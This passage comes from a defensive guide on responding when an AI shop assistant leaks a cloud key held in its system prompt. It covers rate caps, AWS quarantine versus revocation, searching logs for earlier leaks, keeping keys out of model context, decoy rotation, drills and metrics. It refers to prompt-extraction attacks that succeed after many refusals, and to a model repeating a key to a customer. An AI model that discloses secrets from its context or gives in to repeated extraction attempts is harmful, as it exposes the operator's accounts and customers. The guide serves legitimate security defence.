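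Finally, the shop can limit how much the software does without a person. It might allow one automatic key replacement and 50 suspended sessions an hour, and call an engineer for anything beyond that. The limit shouldn't apply to withholding answers, or an outsider could use it up and then steal without being blocked.

A cap also limits the harm from accidents. CanaryRAG, the defence that plants strings in retrieved passages, raised false alarms on up to 0.15% of harmless questions. At that rate, a million answers a day would produce 1,500 false alarms, or about 60 an hour. A shop that suspended a session for each one would reach the cap of 50 in most hours even without an attacker, which would show that the rule was too strict.

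### Quarantine or revocation

When AWS learns that someone has published a customer's key, it may attach a quarantine policy to the key's user. The policy forbids a list of actions, including starting servers, creating users, reading stored files and running Bedrock's language models. AWS describes its aim as limiting unauthorised charges "while not impacting the existing resources". The key keeps working for anything else the user was allowed to do. Constantin (2026), in *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work*, notes that this leaves many damaging actions possible. For example, the current list doesn't include stopping servers.

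The quarantine can also disrupt the customer more than its stated aim suggests. An assistant that used the quarantined key to run a Bedrock model or read files would stop working. The policy also blocks the quarantined user from deactivating or deleting access keys, so a playbook needs a separate identity to do that.

Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) shows how often owners leave a leaked key working. On 10 August 2026, the company re-tested 10,616 AWS keys that had appeared in public code, datasets and logs over the previous four years. All had worked when its scanners first found them, and 88% still did. Among 7,590 users with a working key, 929 (12%) had the quarantine policy. Of these, 112 had the original version, which AWS stopped applying in 2023, so their owners had left the keys working for about three years or more after AWS warned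 them.

The 929 is probably a minimum, because Truffle Security could read the policies of only 1,157 users. The 88% excludes keys that owners revoked before the scanners found them, so it isn't the share of all leaked keys that survive. Only 13.7% of the users whose keys the company could list had a newer key, but this figure leaves out owners who had replaced a leaked key and deleted it, because the company looked only at keys that still worked. Many of the accounts seem to be abandoned experiments, with median spending of three cents in July, but 768 of the working keys gave full control of a company's account.

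AWS doesn't revoke these keys because it can't know which of a customer's systems depend on them, and it considers replacing them the customer's responsibility, as Techzine reports. The shop knows or can find out which systems use a key, so it has less reason to stop at a quarantine. A quarantine makes sense when the shop can't replace a key within minutes, but it should have a deadline. After 24 hours, for example, the incident could go to a manager, who must either have the key revoked or record why it remains active.

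If AWS quarantines one of the shop's users, the shop should treat that as an alert too. Elastic's rule for this event rates it as high severity. The rule's description lists only the first two versions of the quarantine policy. AWS created a third in August 2024, so operators should check that their copy of the rule covers it.

### Finding the cause and earlier leaks

At 14:08 the engineer has a suspended session, a new key and a saved conversation. The immediate cause is easy to find because the leaked key is in the system prompt. A developer put it there, no scanner checked the prompt before release, and the model included it in a reply to a customer. The shop can fix all three problems. Microsoft advises investigators to expect several contributing causes in AI incidents and not to wait until they have isolated a single defect.

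The engineer also has to look for anything else that was exposed. In May 2026, the journalist Brian Krebs reported that a contractor for CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had put AWS keys and database passwords in a public code repository. The repository disappeared within hours. *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live 2 Days After Krebs Reported* describes another key in the same files, which gave write access to the agency's entire GitHub organisation and still worked two days after the report, while attention went to the AWS keys. In the shop's case, the engineer should run a scanner over the whole saved context, including the system prompt, tool results and order notes.

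Other leaks may have gone undetected before the first alarm. If a detector catches a share r of leaks, and the leaks are independent, it misses (1 − r)/r leaks on average before it first raises an alarm. A detector that catches half of leaks misses an average of one, and a detector that catches 30% misses more than two.

The search for earlier leaks should start from the day the key entered the prompt. If the shop keeps old versions of its prompts, as the Coalition recommends, the engineer can look up that date. Suppose it was 40 days ago and the assistant has since given about 40 million answers. If comparing each answer with the key takes three milliseconds, the search takes 33 hours on one processor or about an hour on 32. The search should include tool-call arguments and link addresses. It will still miss altered copies of the key, so the engineer should also ask the courier for its record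 of requests and check for network addresses that don't belong to the shop. If the shop deletes conversations after seven days, it can't rule out a leak in the other 33 days and should assume that somebody may have the key.

### Moving the secret out of the context

A key deleted from the system prompt can still be misused, because copies remain in logs, in saved conversations and possibly at the model's provider. Truffle Security found that programmers often remove secrets from code without disabling them. Of more than 22,000 working secrets it found on the code-sharing sites GitLab and Bitbucket, 80.9% still worked six months later. It found no attempt to fix the problem in 63.7% of cases. In another 33%, the developer had replaced the secret in the current version of the file, but it remained in the file's history.

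In 5.9% of the repositories, a developer had removed a secret and later added it or another one. The shop could easily do the same. If the assistant has been copying the key from its prompt into each parcel lookup, lookups will fail when the key changes, and the quickest fix is to paste the new key into the prompt. A lasting fix is to have the lookup tool attach the key itself. A scanner that checks every new prompt before release would catch a key that had been put back.

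Reducing what the model can access is better than relying on detection, because an agent with a valid key may have used it by the time an alert arrives. McDaniel (2026) makes this argument for GitGuardian in *AI Agent Threat Response*, and recommends repairing exposed access first, then adding honeytokens and live monitoring for what remains. GitGuardian sells tools for finding exposed credentials, but the recommended order is sensible regardless of that commercial interest.

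*AWS Security Digest #260* describes one design in which an agent receives only a fake AWS key. The agent sends its requests to a proxy, which checks them, signs them again with the real key and logs what the agent did. If the agent leaks its key, nobody can use it to access anything. If the fake key were replaced with a genuine key to an empty account, it could also serve as a decoy.

AWS reports that exposed long-term credentials are the most common way into the accounts its incident response team investigates, and it recommends temporary ones. If a credential expires after an hour, copies in last month's logs no longer work, but expiry doesn't stop a thief who uses the credential within seconds. The study notes on exposed AWS keys also recommend cancelling any temporary credentials that someone may have obtained with a leaked long-term key, because these can keep working after the key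 is gone.

### Replacing exposed honeytokens

Once a marker string has leaked, the shop should replace it, and pytest-wardenbot recommends rerunning the tests with the new string after the repair. The shop should keep the old string in the registry, marked as exposed. If it turns up later, the shop knows the text predates the repair and doesn't have to investigate the current prompt.

A decoy credential needs replacing once someone has tried it, because the thief may now recognise it as a decoy. The shop should plant the replacement in the same place if it has reason to think the thief still has access. It should leave the old decoy active, since someone else may have bought it and any attempt to use it would reveal that. Before replacing anything, the engineer should save the record of where each decoy was, because changing the registry first could destroy the link between the alarm and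 its source.

### Testing the chain with planted leaks

The response in the example has eight steps after the gateway stops the answer, from sending the event to deactivating the old key. If each works 98% of the time and failures are independent, all eight succeed in only 85% of incidents. Testing each part separately won't reveal an outdated phone number or a playbook that lacks permission to deactivate a key, so the shop should also plant a leak and watch the whole sequence.

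This test needs a real key with no useful permissions, rather than the made-up one from the scanner test, because the courier can't deactivate a key it never issued. The shop adds the real key to its list of secrets. As in the scanner test, a small program stands in for the model and returns the key. The engineers then check that the customer's screen doesn't show the key, that the courier refuses it afterwards, and that the phone rang. They should also search every log for the key in plain text.

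LiteLLM's bug exposed request headers rather than the model's answers, so the engineers should also search for the key that the application uses to call the gateway. They should repeat the drill, this time with an answer that reaches the test customer, because the playbook has different steps for that case.

The Coalition recommends discussion exercises every quarter and practical drills in which the team measures its response times. The shop should run some drills at night, when the engineer on duty is most likely to miss a call. People also need practice in deciding what to do, which an automated test can't provide. In one exercise, the team could receive an alert that looks like a false alarm but isn't. In another, they could decide whether to switch off the assistant in the week before Christmas.

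The repair needs repeated testing because a model may refuse an attack many times before it complies. Suppose an attack extracted the system prompt in 5% of attempts before the repair. If the repair did nothing, there would still be a chance of 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, that 20 attempts in a row all failed. The shop would need 59 failed attempts to bring that chance below 5%. The customer's assistant in the Quarkslab case might have passed even that test, since it refused about 130 times before its first leak. Microsoft also recommends a watch period after each repair, with continued testing under varied conditions.

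### What to measure

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Time until the key is useless | from the leak until the issuer refuses the key |
| Time until a person responds | from the alert until someone acknowledges it |
| Complete drills | the share of planted leaks in which every step succeeded |
| Needless suspensions | harmless sessions suspended per million answers |
| Overdue keys | leaked keys that still work after their deadline |
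| Repeated causes | leaks from a cause that the shop had recorded as repaired |
| Outside reports | incidents that someone outside the shop noticed first |

The containment time for a leaked key should end only when the issuer rejects the key. If AWS had ended it at quarantine, it would have counted all 929 quarantined keys in Truffle Security's sample as contained.

The shop should report the slowest case along with the median, because the slowest case is the one the engineers need to explain. If nine drills take 25 seconds and the tenth takes three hours, the median is still 25 seconds. The mean is about 18 minutes, which is not close to the time of any drill.

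The number of incidents is a poor measure of safety because a better detector finds more of them. A team under pressure can also lower the number by closing alerts quickly. The number of incidents a team learns about from outsiders is harder to lower without detecting more. Capital One had logs of its intruder's activity in 2019, according to the Coalition, but learned of the breach from an outsider after the intruder had copied data on more than 106 million people.
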